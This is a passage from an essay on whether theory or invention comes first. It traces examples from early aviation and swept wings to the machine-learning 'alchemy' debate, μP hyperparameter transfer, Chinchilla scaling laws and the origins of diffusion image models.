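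Wilbur and Orville Wright worked from tables of measurements. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, so they built a small wind tunnel in their bicycle shop and tested up to 200 miniature wings. They found that a standard constant in the lift formula, dating from the eighteenth century, was about 50% too high. They designed their next glider from their own figures and made a powered flight on 17 December 1903.

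A year later Ludwig Prandtl, a German engineer, showed that friction matters mainly in a thin layer of air next to the surface, so one can ignore it nearly everywhere else. By 1919 he had a theory of lift for real wings, which included a formula for the drag that a wing creates by producing lift. For a given lift and speed, this drag falls with the square of the wingspan, so a designer could now work out on paper that lengthening a wing from 10 metres to 12 would cut it by about 31%.

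High-speed flight is an even better example, because the theory came before the machines. In 1935 Adolf Busemann, who had worked with Prandtl, argued that very fast aircraft should have backward-slanting wings. Roughly, only the part of the airflow at right angles to the wing's front edge determines when shock waves form. With a slant of 35 degrees, a wing flying at 85% of the speed of sound behaves as if it were flying at about 70%. No aircraft then was fast enough to need this. German engineers tested the idea in wind tunnels during the war, and Robert Jones worked it out independently in the United States. Boeing redesigned its B-47 bomber in 1945 after one of its engineers saw the German results. Messerschmitt had come close without the theory when it slanted the wings of an early jet slightly, but it did so to balance the aircraft, and the angle was too small to help much.

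Boris Hanin, a mathematician who studies neural networks, described this kind of sequence in Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks*. In his comparison, engineers built great trains first, then needed theory to get to rockets. Swept wings fit the comparison well. Theory was most useful when engineers were trying something they had no experience with and mistakes were expensive.

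### The projects nobody remembers

None of this gives a rate of return, because people write histories of research that proved useful and rarely write about the biologist who spent the same summer studying a different bacterium that had no practical use. This is survivorship bias, and for basic research it is partly deliberate. Brock and Freeze received the Golden Goose Award, which honors odd-sounding federal research that later brought large benefits. A congressman conceived the award to teach his colleagues the value of basic science. An alliance that promotes funding for basic science commissioned the Nautilus article.

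Suppose a government funds 1,000 projects at $1 million each. Ten of them return $60 million apiece, and the rest produce nothing of practical value. An account of only those ten would show $10 million of research returning $600 million, or 60 times its cost, even though the programme as a whole lost 40% of its money. If one of the ten had returned $5 billion instead, the programme would have returned more than five times its cost. The success stories would be equally appealing in either case, so judging the programme requires counting the other 990 projects too. This is one reason economists turned to large sets of grants and patents.

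Ishino and Ishino are unusual in recording some disappointments. They isolated two enzymes from a microbe that grows at 105°C, hoping to find an even tougher enzyme for PCR. Neither worked better than an existing product, so they abandoned both, although they had learned something new about how such microbes copy their DNA.

Tinkerers benefit from the same bias. There were a great many flying machines before 1903, and most of their inventors are forgotten.

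### Is machine learning alchemy?

The order of theory and invention became a subject of debate in machine learning in December 2017, at the conference then called NIPS. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley had won an award for a ten-year-old paper. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy", according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017). He meant that researchers had accumulated tricks that worked but that they barely understood, such as batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations during training.

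Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. He replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the artefact has "almost always" come before the theory in the history of technology, as with the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He thought complaining about the lack of theory was like criticising Watt for not being Carnot. Theory comes later, he argued, because theorists naturally prefer simple phenomena and take up complicated ones only when they become practically important.

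LeCun is right about steam and flight, but "almost always" is too strong, and RSA is a clear exception. His list also depends on which theory he pairs with which machine. Radio came before information theory but after Maxwell's work, which is why Flexner could use it to argue the opposite. Speaking in CBMM's *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?* (2020), the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio described how people built telegraphs and electric motors after Volta published his battery in 1800, without really knowing what electricity was. Maxwell's theory came some 60 years after the battery, so it followed those machines but preceded radio.

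LeCun may also not have been answering what Rahimi had asked for. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote, "I don't think the problem is one of theory." He respected people who could build working systems by intuition, and wanted them to give everyone else simple experiments and simple theorems to learn from. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that by rigour he and Rahimi mainly meant better experiments, like a physicist's, rather than trying things until one beats a benchmark. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed some concrete habits the next year, such as deleting the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works.

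That is very close to what Watt and the Wrights did. Watt measured where the steam went. The Wrights noticed that the accepted numbers were wrong, built a small apparatus and tested one wing shape after another. They had no theory like the ones Carnot and Prandtl later developed, but they weren't alchemists either. So the two histories in which the machine came first support LeCun on the order of events and Rahimi on how to work before the theory arrives.

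LeCun's more serious charge was that demanding theory does harm. Some methods have a convex loss, which roughly means that the loss has a single valley, so it can be proved that training will reach the bottom. Neural networks have no such guarantee. According to LeCun, researchers therefore dropped them for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, in favour of methods they could prove things about. He compared this to looking for your car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

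LeCun lived through this period and was on the losing side of it. Theory can't have been the only reason, since computers were slow, data sets were small, and convex methods often did as well or better on the problems of the time. Lorenzo Rosasco, a theorist on the same panel as Poggio, remembers the middle of the 2000s as "golden years", because people could analyse the methods they used, and the mathematics was precise enough to guide design to some extent. Both accounts can be true, since the theory of convex methods may have greatly helped the people who used them while drawing attention away from something better.

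The history of flight supports LeCun's view. The Wrights flew without a theory of lift for real wings, which wasn't developed until about 1919. But theorists still have good reason to study simple cases. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* argues that starting with the simplest case and working outwards makes sense when the goal is to understand a subject and not just to solve a particular problem. Carnot did this with his frictionless engine. The harm comes when engineers have to limit themselves to the simple cases too.

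### Where science helps inventors most

Some inventions seem to need science much more than others. Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, treat invention as a search through combinations of components. Science can lead inventors to useful combinations more directly, rule out hopeless ones, and give them a reason to keep going after failures. Using patent data, they found that science helps most when the components are highly coupled, meaning a change to one alters how the others perform.

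If a machine has ten settings with five options each, and the settings don't affect one another, an inventor can tune them one at a time in 50 trials. If the settings are coupled, so that each affects all the others, the inventor may have to consider all 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million. Nobody can try them all, so even a rough idea of where to look helps a lot.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* gives the inkjet printer as an example. Kelvin published the basic concept in 1867, and IBM, Xerox and others later spent millions on it without getting a reliable product, because the ink's chemistry, the layout of the heating elements and the shape of the electrical signal all affected one another. After a technician at Hewlett-Packard made an initial breakthrough, his colleagues read physics journals to learn how bubbles form in superheated liquids,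 then did the remaining research themselves. Another company was trying to make dampers from a fluid that thickens in an electric field when an engineer there calculated that even the best possible version would be impractical. The company had used physics to find out when to give up on an approach, much as Carnot's readers could, and it succeeded after switching to magnetic fluids.

The same article lists some signs of a coupled design: inventors struggle to explain why their innovations work, the innovations work only within a small "sweet spot", and a small change can crash the whole system. Neural networks have all three. A learning rate slightly too high can ruin a training run, and in one of the bug reports behind Rahimi's talk, changing only the order in which the computer added up numbers led training to a very different solution. Recht described a deeper kind of coupling, in which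 engineers adjust a network's architecture until the usual optimizers can train it, so the architecture comes to depend on the optimizer. With a different optimizer that lowers the training loss faster, the network may do worse on new data.

Fleming and Sorenson's evidence doesn't fit neural networks perfectly. Engineers do reuse standard layers from one network to the next, much as they reuse standard electronic parts. Their evidence also comes from patents, which cover little of the work in this field, and inventors who read scientific papers may simply be better inventors.

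An alternative to science is to try a huge number of combinations and keep whatever works. Edison tested around 1,000 combinations of filament, vacuum, voltage and bulb. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends this approach when trials are inexpensive and the test of success is clear. Small neural networks meet both conditions, since they take little computing to train and comparing their losses shows which did better. That probably explains much of how the field got so far by trial and error. Very large networks meet only the second condition, because a single training run can use up much of the budget.

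## Setting up a large network from experiments on small ones

Because trial and error is expensive on very large networks, engineers experiment on small ones and use the results to set up the large one. They need to know how the best settings change as a network grows, and how large a network to build with the computation they have. Theorists answered the first question with the maximal update parametrization, or μP. Researchers answered the second with scaling laws, which are formulas they fitted to measurements.

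### Infinitely wide networks

μP grew out of a question with no obvious use: what would a neural network do if its layers were infinitely wide? Theorists like this case for the same reason that physicists like a gas with infinitely many molecules. Individual units stop mattering, and a few averages describe the whole.

In the 1990s Radford Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and random weights approaches a Gaussian process as the layer gets wider. A Gaussian process is a well-understood kind of random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Others extended the result to deep networks in 2018, but it still covered only untrained networks.

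The same year, Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler worked out what training does to an infinitely wide network. With their scaling of the weights, each weight moves so little that a linear approximation around the starting point describes the network accurately. The course of training is determined by a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. The mathematics is solvable, but the activations inside the network barely change, so unlike real networks, it never learns new features of its data.

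Several groups found a different limit that avoids this. They made the last layer's starting weights proportional to 1/n, where n is the width, rather than the usual 1/√n. The network's output is then almost zero at the start, and the layers below must change substantially to produce the right answers. In 2020 Greg Yang and Edward Hu, at Microsoft, examined every rule in which the starting weights and learning rates are powers of the width. According to Simon and colleagues' summary, some rules make training diverge or have no effect, and the rest lead to either the tangent-kernel limit or one in which features evolve. μP is the rule that lets features evolve in every layer.

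Settings should carry over from narrow networks to wide ones because networks under μP approach a limit as width grows. If they behave more and more alike as they widen, their best learning rates should also converge.

### Why the learning rate must fall with width

The rule for the learning rate comes from how sums grow. Suppose a unit in a network of width n computes a weighted sum of n inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. The starting weights are random and independent of the inputs, so the terms partly cancel and the typical size of the sum grows like √n. With weights of size 1, it would be about 16 at width 256 and 91 at width 8,192. Engineers therefore start with weights of about 1/√n, which keeps the typical size of the sum near 1 at any width.

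The weight changes in a training step don't cancel in this way. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the changes all push the sum in the same direction. Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradients so that every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η. One step therefore changes the sum by about η × n. For the change to be the same at every width, η has to be proportional to 1/n.

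Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.004. One step changes the sum by about 256 × 0.004, or roughly 1. At width 8,192, the same rate would change it by about 33, which would wreck the activations. Because the larger network is 32 times as wide, μP divides the rate by 32, which gives 0.000125. Each step then changes the sum by about 8,192 × 0.000125, or roughly 1 again.

This rule applies to the weights between hidden layers. Under Adam, the input weights keep the same learning rate at every width because the number of inputs doesn't grow. μP also changes attention by dividing the dot product of a query and a key by d, their dimension, instead of the usual √d. Dividing by √d is right if the query and key are unrelated, but training aligns them, so their dot product grows like d.

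An engineer can't get the same benefit by lowering a single learning rate for the whole network. The input weights of a wide model would then hardly learn, because their steps weren't too big before the reduction.

### The first tests

*Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI, turned the theory into a tuning method.

The team first showed why copying settings from a narrow network to a wide one usually fails. In a simple image classifier with the standard setup, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192.

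They next tested 256 combinations of settings on a language model with 13 million parameters and copied the best to BERT-large, which has 350 million. The search used about as much computation as training BERT-large once. The resulting model had a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings. When they copied settings between the same two sizes without μP, training diverged.

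The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers tuned a model of 40 million parameters, 168 times smaller, using 7% of the compute needed to train the large one. The large model, trained with the resulting settings, beat the published 6.7-billion-parameter model on most tests and was comparable to one twice its size.

The GPT-3 comparison is weaker than it sounds because some of the improvement may have come from other differences between the two models. The team trained their own baseline with the original settings, but discovered afterwards that the baseline used an older form of attention than the μP model. They also had to train the μP model with more precise arithmetic because it kept diverging, and they lacked the resources to rerun the baseline the same way. The BERT result doesn't have these problems, and the main claim, that settings found on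 a tiny model work on a huge one, doesn't depend on the baseline.

*Tensor Programs V* also lists settings that don't carry over. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, is one of them, because the right amount depends on the size of the dataset as well as the model. The theory covered only width, and copying settings to deeper models worked for some types of transformer but not others.

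For the method to be useful, the narrow model must be wide enough that its best settings no longer change much with width, but it must still perform much worse than the wide model, or there would be no reason to train the wide one. Such widths clearly exist, but the team couldn't explain why. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists have since found evidence that a small set of statistics determines the best settings and stabilizes quickly as a network widens, but the theory still doesn't fully explain how well the method works.

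### Depth, batch size and longer training

Big models are wider than small ones, and they also have more layers and train on more data in larger batches. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, combines rules for all of these differences.

The team took its rule for batches from theorists who had modelled training as a continuous random process, like the path of a pollen grain in water. A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy, so under Adam the learning rate must grow with the square root of the batch size to keep the path roughly the same. It doubles when each step uses four times as many examples. The team added a similar rule for the amount of data, under which the learning rate halves when there is four times as much data and the batch size stays the same.

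Researchers searched for good settings on a model with 50 million parameters, then used them unchanged in a training run with about 600 times as much computation. They also tuned 13 kinds of component separately, which would take too much computation on a large model. On the small model, shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separate ones. The gain was smaller on the large model, where shared settings needed 1.32 times as much. Separate settings therefore saved about 24% of the large model's training, which would be $2.4 million on a $10 million run.

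The rule for depth is less settled. Each block of a transformer adds its result to a token's running vector, so each addition should be smaller in a model with more blocks. Theorists have proposed dividing each addition by the number of blocks or by its square root. In *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used fairly elementary algebra to argue that the answer depends on what is in a block. If a block applies only one matrix of weights, dividing by the square root is enough. Transformer blocks apply at least two in a row, and changing them all in the same training step creates an extra term that requires dividing by the full number of blocks. In their tests on small language models, the square-root rule often failed. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the learning rate transferred under both rules, and that the square root did slightly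 better on their largest model.

### A proof for a simplified network

For years, the claim that learning rates transfer under μP was supported by a plausible heuristic argument and experiments. Hayou (2026) gave the first proof in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*. The proof covers deep linear networks trained with plain gradient descent on a squared error. These networks have many layers but lack the simple nonlinear functions that real networks apply between layers.

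In such a network, the output after one training step is a polynomial in the learning rate. Hayou showed that as the network widens, every term above the first power vanishes, so the loss becomes a parabola with its lowest point at a fixed learning rate. If there is one training example, scaled to have an average squared entry of 1, the best rate for the first step approaches 1 divided by the number of trained layers. With four such layers, it is close to 0.25 at any large width. The gap between a real network's best rate and this limit shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the width, so quadrupling the width halves the gap. Under the standard setup, the best rate approaches zero as the network widens.

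Hayou also proved that the best learning rate converges for any fixed number of training steps. This confirms that the mechanism exists, but doesn't guarantee that it operates in a language model, because the proof doesn't cover Adam, attention or nonlinear units.

### Weight decay and a broken assumption

The most serious challenge to the theory is *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025). Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the usual version of Adam, it multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is another setting engineers choose. The training steps make the weights grow, the decay makes them shrink, and eventually the two balance. From then on, the size of a step relative to the weights depends only on the product ηλ.

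In the earlier example, μP cut the learning rate from 0.004 to 0.000125. Suppose λ was 0.1 on the narrow network. If the engineer leaves it at 0.1, the product of the learning rate and λ falls by a factor of 32, and the relative steps end up about 5.7 times smaller on the wide network, as the theory recommends. If the engineer raises λ to 3.2 instead, the product stays at 0.0004, and the relative steps end up equal on both networks. This contradicts the theory, but several teams had found that learning rates transfer much better this way.

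The derivation of μP assumes that a layer's weight updates line up with its inputs far more closely than its weights do, by a factor that grows like √n, where n is the network's width. Kosson and colleagues measured this factor in language models during training. The assumption held at the start, but the factor soon fell to about 1 at every width.

The assumption fails later in training for two reasons. First, after enough steps, the weights consist mostly of past steps, so they line up with the inputs about as well as a new step does. Second, the derivation works best when each step uses a few examples, but these models used about a million tokens per step. Each step adds up the adjustments for all the tokens, so the adjustment for one token is mixed with interference from the others. If the gradients are unrelated, this interference exceeds the token's own contribution by a factor equal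 to the square root of the ratio of batch size to width, or about 23 for a million tokens and a width of 2,048. The assumption holds at first because gradients tend to agree early in training.

On this account, μP mainly keeps the first steps small, and weight decay gradually cancels its effect. Engineers already do something similar deliberately with warmup, in which the learning rate starts low and rises over the first part of training. Kosson and colleagues could largely reproduce the benefits of μP by using the standard learning rate with a stronger, exponential warmup, although it sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. An ordinary linear warmup wasn't enough, even when it lasted for half the training run.

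Their main tests used models of up to about a billion parameters. They still recommend μP with the adjusted weight decay as a practical method and dispute only the explanation of why it works. If they are right, theorists derived a useful rule from an assumption that holds for only a small part of training.

### Rules that engineers fitted instead

An engineer who doesn't trust the theory can train models of several sizes and fit a curve to the best learning rate for each. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* with four models of between 550 million and 3 billion parameters. In their formula, the best rate is proportional to N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the best rate by about 14%, and doubling the number of tokens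 lowers it by about 22%.

They then trained models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the rate from the formula and once with settings transferred by μP. At both sizes, the model using the formula's rate scored higher on tests of general knowledge in English and Chinese, and it stayed ahead for most of training.

This is the largest direct comparison here, and its result went against the theory. But the researchers had to combine several extensions of μP, and a mistake in any of them could have spoiled the result. They describe changing weight decay in proportion to the learning rate. If they also did this when changing the width, they did the opposite of what Kosson and colleagues found to be necessary. They also used models that use only some of their parameters for each token, which the original theory didn't cover.

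Zhou and colleagues also tuned four groups of parameters separately and gained almost nothing, while the Apple team gained a lot from separate tuning. The two results may not conflict, because the Apple team tuned more components and more settings, including the starting weights and Adam's internal constants.

Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026), in *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, object that μP still requires tuning on a small model, which the engineer has to repeat for every new architecture. They hold the magnitude of each weight matrix fixed during training and set its learning rate from its shape alone. They measured the single constant in this rule once, on small image classifiers, then used it unchanged on language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Models trained this way roughly matched ordinary models that they had tuned individually. They didn't compare their method with μP, so it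 is unclear which an engineer should prefer.

### How much credit the theory deserves for μP

Neal and Jacot's group were not trying to make tuning easier, so this use of their work seems to have been unforeseen. The last step was more deliberate, since the team that invented the µP rule also turned it into a tuning method and released software for it. Microsoft Research's *µTransfer* says that insights about how sums behave in very wide networks "motivated us to develop µP". Hayou calls the transfer of settings a nice by-product of the search for a limit in which features evolve. The transfer of settings was an indirect return on the early work, but the tuning method itself came from applied research by theorists.

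Engineers drew on the finding. *Tensor Programs V* describes itself as "the first major *practical* payoff" of the theory in the earlier papers of its series. Kosson and colleagues list several openly documented language models whose developers used versions of μP, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. The evidence is weaker for commercial models whose training methods are secret. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used μP. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites *Tensor Programs V*, which is weak evidence by itself, though half of the paper's ten authors worked at OpenAI.

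Engineers might have found similar tuning rules without the theory, since they had already got part of the way. When OpenAI trained the GPT-3 family in 2020, before the tuning method existed, it used a learning rate ten times lower for the widest model than for the narrowest, which was one-sixteenth as wide. μP on its own would have called for a sixteenfold cut, though the models also differed in depth and batch size. Zhou and colleagues' formula shows that engineers can get further still by fitting formulas to experimental results.

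A different rule for each type of layer would probably have been harder to find by trial and error than a rule for a single learning rate, because engineers would have had to vary many coupled settings at once. Even here, theory may have had only a modest head start. In 2024 Katie Everett and colleagues found that the standard setup works as well or better once each layer has its own suitably scaled learning rate, without μP's special treatment of the output layer and attention. Judging by this record, I think theory saved engineers some years of fitting and gave them a reason to look at layers separately.

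The tangent kernel deserves some of the credit too. Its failure to learn features was what sent theorists looking for a better limit.

### Choosing the size of the model

μP helps to set up a model of a given size, but somebody still has to choose the size. With a fixed budget, an engineer can train a large model on a little data or a small model on a lot. Scaling laws are the usual way to decide. A common form is

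L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for a limited model, and the third is the penalty for limited data. Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by training many models and fitting the formula to their losses.

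Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. For each token, making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and computing the gradients takes about four more operations per parameter.

The best split follows from a short calculation. If C is fixed, making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less data. The model penalty then falls by about a% of itself, and the data penalty rises by about b% of itself. At the best split these changes cancel:

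a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N shows that the best model size grows like C^(b/(a+b)), and the best amount of data like C^(a/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, both grow like the square root of C, so an engineer with 100 times the computation should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models and concluded that most of any extra computation should go into a larger model. They estimated that ten times the computation was best used to train a model with about 5.4 times the parameters on only 1.9 times the data. Over the next two years, developers built very large models and trained many of them, including DeepMind's Gopher, on roughly 300 billion tokens.

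Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of data. They concluded that model size and data should grow about equally. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same computation as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. The predictions below use their published constants: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

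| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | About 1 | 20 |
| Computation (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Penalty for limited model | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's shortage of data added five times as much to its prediction error as its limited size did. Chinchilla was smaller but trained on more data, and the extra data lowered the error more than the smaller size raised it. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, against 60% for Gopher. It also used about a quarter of the computation to produce each word.

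### Measurement came first

None of these constants came from theory. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured how the error of several kinds of network fell as the training data grew. They found power-law exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas earlier theory had suggested 0.5 or 1. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws and others that scientists found in data before they could explain them. Theorists have traced the power laws to various kinds of structure in the data, but none of their theories can reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks.

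A fitted law can mislead people if the experiments behind it are flawed. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the difference between the OpenAI and DeepMind results to three causes: how the OpenAI team had counted the computation in the last layer, a warmup that was too long for small models, and optimizer settings that the team hadn't adjusted for each model size. The last two are mistakes in setting hyperparameters at different scales, which is the problem μP addresses. Poor settings for small models made large ones look better than they were, and the industry spent two years building models too big for their data.

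The DeepMind analysis also had an error. The formula with the constants above gives an even higher ratio of data to parameters than Chinchilla's, but Hoffmann's team got about 20 tokens per parameter from two other methods. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the team had fitted the formula badly. With better constants, the formula agreed with the other two methods.

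Engineers still use scaling laws to plan training. Zhou and colleagues, for example, trained their small models on about 120 billion tokens and used a power law to extrapolate the losses to 500 billion. But few treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target now. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to run the model afterwards. If millions of people will use a model, it can be worth making it smaller and training it on more tokens. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The formula is still useful here because it predicts how much higher the loss will be with the smaller model.

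The scaling laws are a weaker example of an indirect return than μP. Kaplan's team worked at OpenAI, which was building large language models, and they discussed how to divide a computing budget in their paper, so they foresaw the use. Engineers certainly drew on the result, since the DeepMind team chose Chinchilla's size from their own fits before training it. But engineers would probably have had such laws soon anyway. Hestness's group had measured similar curves three years before OpenAI did, and in 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published a formula that predicted error from model size and data together.

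Basic research may also have contributed by training people. Kaplan was a theoretical physicist who had worked on quantum gravity, and physicists commonly plot a quantity over many orders of magnitude to look for a power law. Nobody has measured how much that background mattered, and Hestness's group found their power laws at an industrial laboratory.

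## Generative models and training methods derived from theory

μP and scaling laws help engineers set up networks of a kind they already know how to build. Some researchers have used theory to design something new instead. Image generators that work by removing noise began with an idea from the physics of heat, and at least two large language models of 2025 trained with Muon, an optimizer whose steps come from a short problem in matrix algebra. In both cases the mathematics was in print for years before anyone made it competitive, and experiments changed it along the way.

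### Adding noise and learning to remove it

A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data. If every image had only two greyscale pixels, you could plot the training images as points on a plane, draw a surface whose height shows how common each region is, and pick new points with probability proportional to the height. The same plot for a million-pixel photograph would need a million axes. A network can easily give each possible image x a positive score φ(x), but turning these scores into probabilities requires dividing them by Z, their total over every possible image, and nobody can compute Z.

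Generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in 2014, avoid computing the normalizing constant Z by training one network to generate samples that a second network misclassifies as real. They produced the first realistic images but were hard to train. A GAN trained on images of many kinds of animals might generate only dogs, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023).

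As a postdoc at Stanford, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had a side interest in non-equilibrium thermodynamics, which covers processes such as a drop of ink spreading through water. The ink starts in a complicated shape and ends in a simple state, spread evenly through the water. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues applied the same process to images. They added noise in small steps until only noise remained, then trained a network to reverse each step. They took the idea of gradually converting one distribution into another from the physicist Christopher Jarzynski and from Radford Neal, who also studied infinitely wide networks.

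The forward step is

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_(t−1) + √β_t · noise

where x_t is the image after t steps, the noise is a fresh draw from a normal distribution for every pixel, and β_t is a small number. The first factor shrinks the image slightly so that the pixel values don't keep growing.

The steps have to be small because of a mathematical result from the 1940s, which showed that for many diffusion processes, the reverse process has the same form as the forward one if each step is small enough. Each forward step here adds normally distributed noise, so each reverse step is also close to a normal distribution, and the network only has to learn its mean and spread. The 2015 team trained the network to maximise a lower bound on the probability it gave to the training images, which doesn't require computing the normalising constant Z.

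In its first tests, the method set a record on artificial pictures of overlapping circles and came close to a GAN on handwritten digits. Trained on colour photographs, it produced blobs, one of which Sohl-Dickstein thought looked like a truck. It was also very slow, and few people took it up.

### What was missing until 2020

Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, arrived at nearly the same method by another route. In 2005 the statistician Aapo Hyvärinen had proposed a way to fit probability models without computing Z. The logarithm of φ(x)/Z is log φ(x) − log Z, and Z is the same for every image, so it drops out when you take the gradient with respect to x. This gradient is called the score, and fitting a model to it is called score matching. For a bell curve centred on 3 with variance 1, the score at x is 3 − x, which always points towards the centre. Once you know the score, you can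 generate samples by repeatedly taking a small step in its direction and adding a little noise. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics, after the physicist Paul Langevin, who in 1908 described the random motion of particles in a fluid.

In 2011 Pascal Vincent showed that a network can learn the score by learning to remove noise. But Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, found that the plain version fails on photographs. Nearly all arrangements of pixels look like static, so the network gets no training examples in most of the space where the sampler has to start. The sampler also produces samples in the wrong proportions. In a test with two well-separated clusters, one holding four-fifths of the data, this happened even with the exact scores, because the score inside a cluster does not depend on the cluster's share of the data.

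They solved both problems by training one network on many levels of noise and then sampling from the noisiest level down to the cleanest. Heavy noise fills the empty regions and joins the clusters. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, their generated images had an FID of 25.32. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Song had never heard of diffusion models, and Sohl-Dickstein emailed him after the paper came out to point out the connection.

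Jonathan Ho, who had just finished a doctorate at Berkeley, put the two together. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, rewrote the 2015 bound so that the network predicts the noise in an image, and found that each term then becomes score matching at one level of noise. Training also gets simpler, because many small additions of normal noise amount to one large one:

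x_t = √s_t · x_0 + √(1 − s_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the original image, ε is the combined noise, and s_t is the product of (1 − β) over all the steps so far. One round of training works like this:

1. Pick a training image and a step t at random.
2. Add the right amount of noise in a single jump.
3. Have the network guess ε from the noisy image and t.
4. Change the weights to reduce the squared error, ‖ε − guess‖².

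Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. A little over a third of the way through, s_t is about 0.25. A pixel with value 0.8 and noise of 1 then becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.87 × 1, or about 1.27. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, its squared error is 0.01. By the last step, about 0.6% of the original pixel value is left. To make a new picture, the computer starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards. At each step it removes a little of the noise the network predicts and, except at the last step, adds some fresh noise.

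The 2015 bound supplied the training objective, but it gives each step a different weight. With these values of β, the second step counts more than 25 times as much as the last. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights, which stopped the network from concentrating on details too fine to see. Image quality on CIFAR-10 improved from an FID of 13.51 with the exact bound to 3.17 without the weights, slightly better than the best comparable GAN's 3.26, though the model got slightly worse at estimating the probability of images.

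Better components also helped. The network was a U-Net, a design from medical imaging, with added attention layers. Neither U-Nets nor attention layers were available when Sohl-Dickstein started. Generating 128 larger images still took five minutes on hardware comparable to eight GPUs, and a GAN still did better on pictures of bedrooms.

In 2021 several other teams used language models to guide the method with text. In 2022 Robin Rombach and colleagues reduced the computation it needed by running it on a compressed version of the image, which led to Stable Diffusion. DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen also use variants of Ho's model, and OpenAI's 2024 video generator, Sora, is a diffusion model. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists proteins, new materials and weather forecasts among the method's other uses. The image generator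 that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025 instead builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text.

### Credit for diffusion models

The return on Langevin's and Jarzynski's physics was indirect because neither was trying to generate images. The 2015 work by Sohl-Dickstein's team was use-inspired, and its return was direct, because the team was trying to build a better generative model. Engineers clearly drew on that work. Ho and colleagues derived their sampler's settings from the forward process, whereas Song and Ermon had set theirs by hand.

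Song nearly arrived at the same method without knowing about Sohl-Dickstein's earlier paper, so if Sohl-Dickstein had never studied thermodynamics, good image generators of this kind would probably have arrived only a year or two later. But Song was also working from theory. Engineers had been training networks to remove noise since at least 2008, mainly to learn useful features, and it took Vincent's calculation to connect such a network with the score. Song's success therefore shows that thermodynamics was replaceable, but not that trial and error would have been enough.

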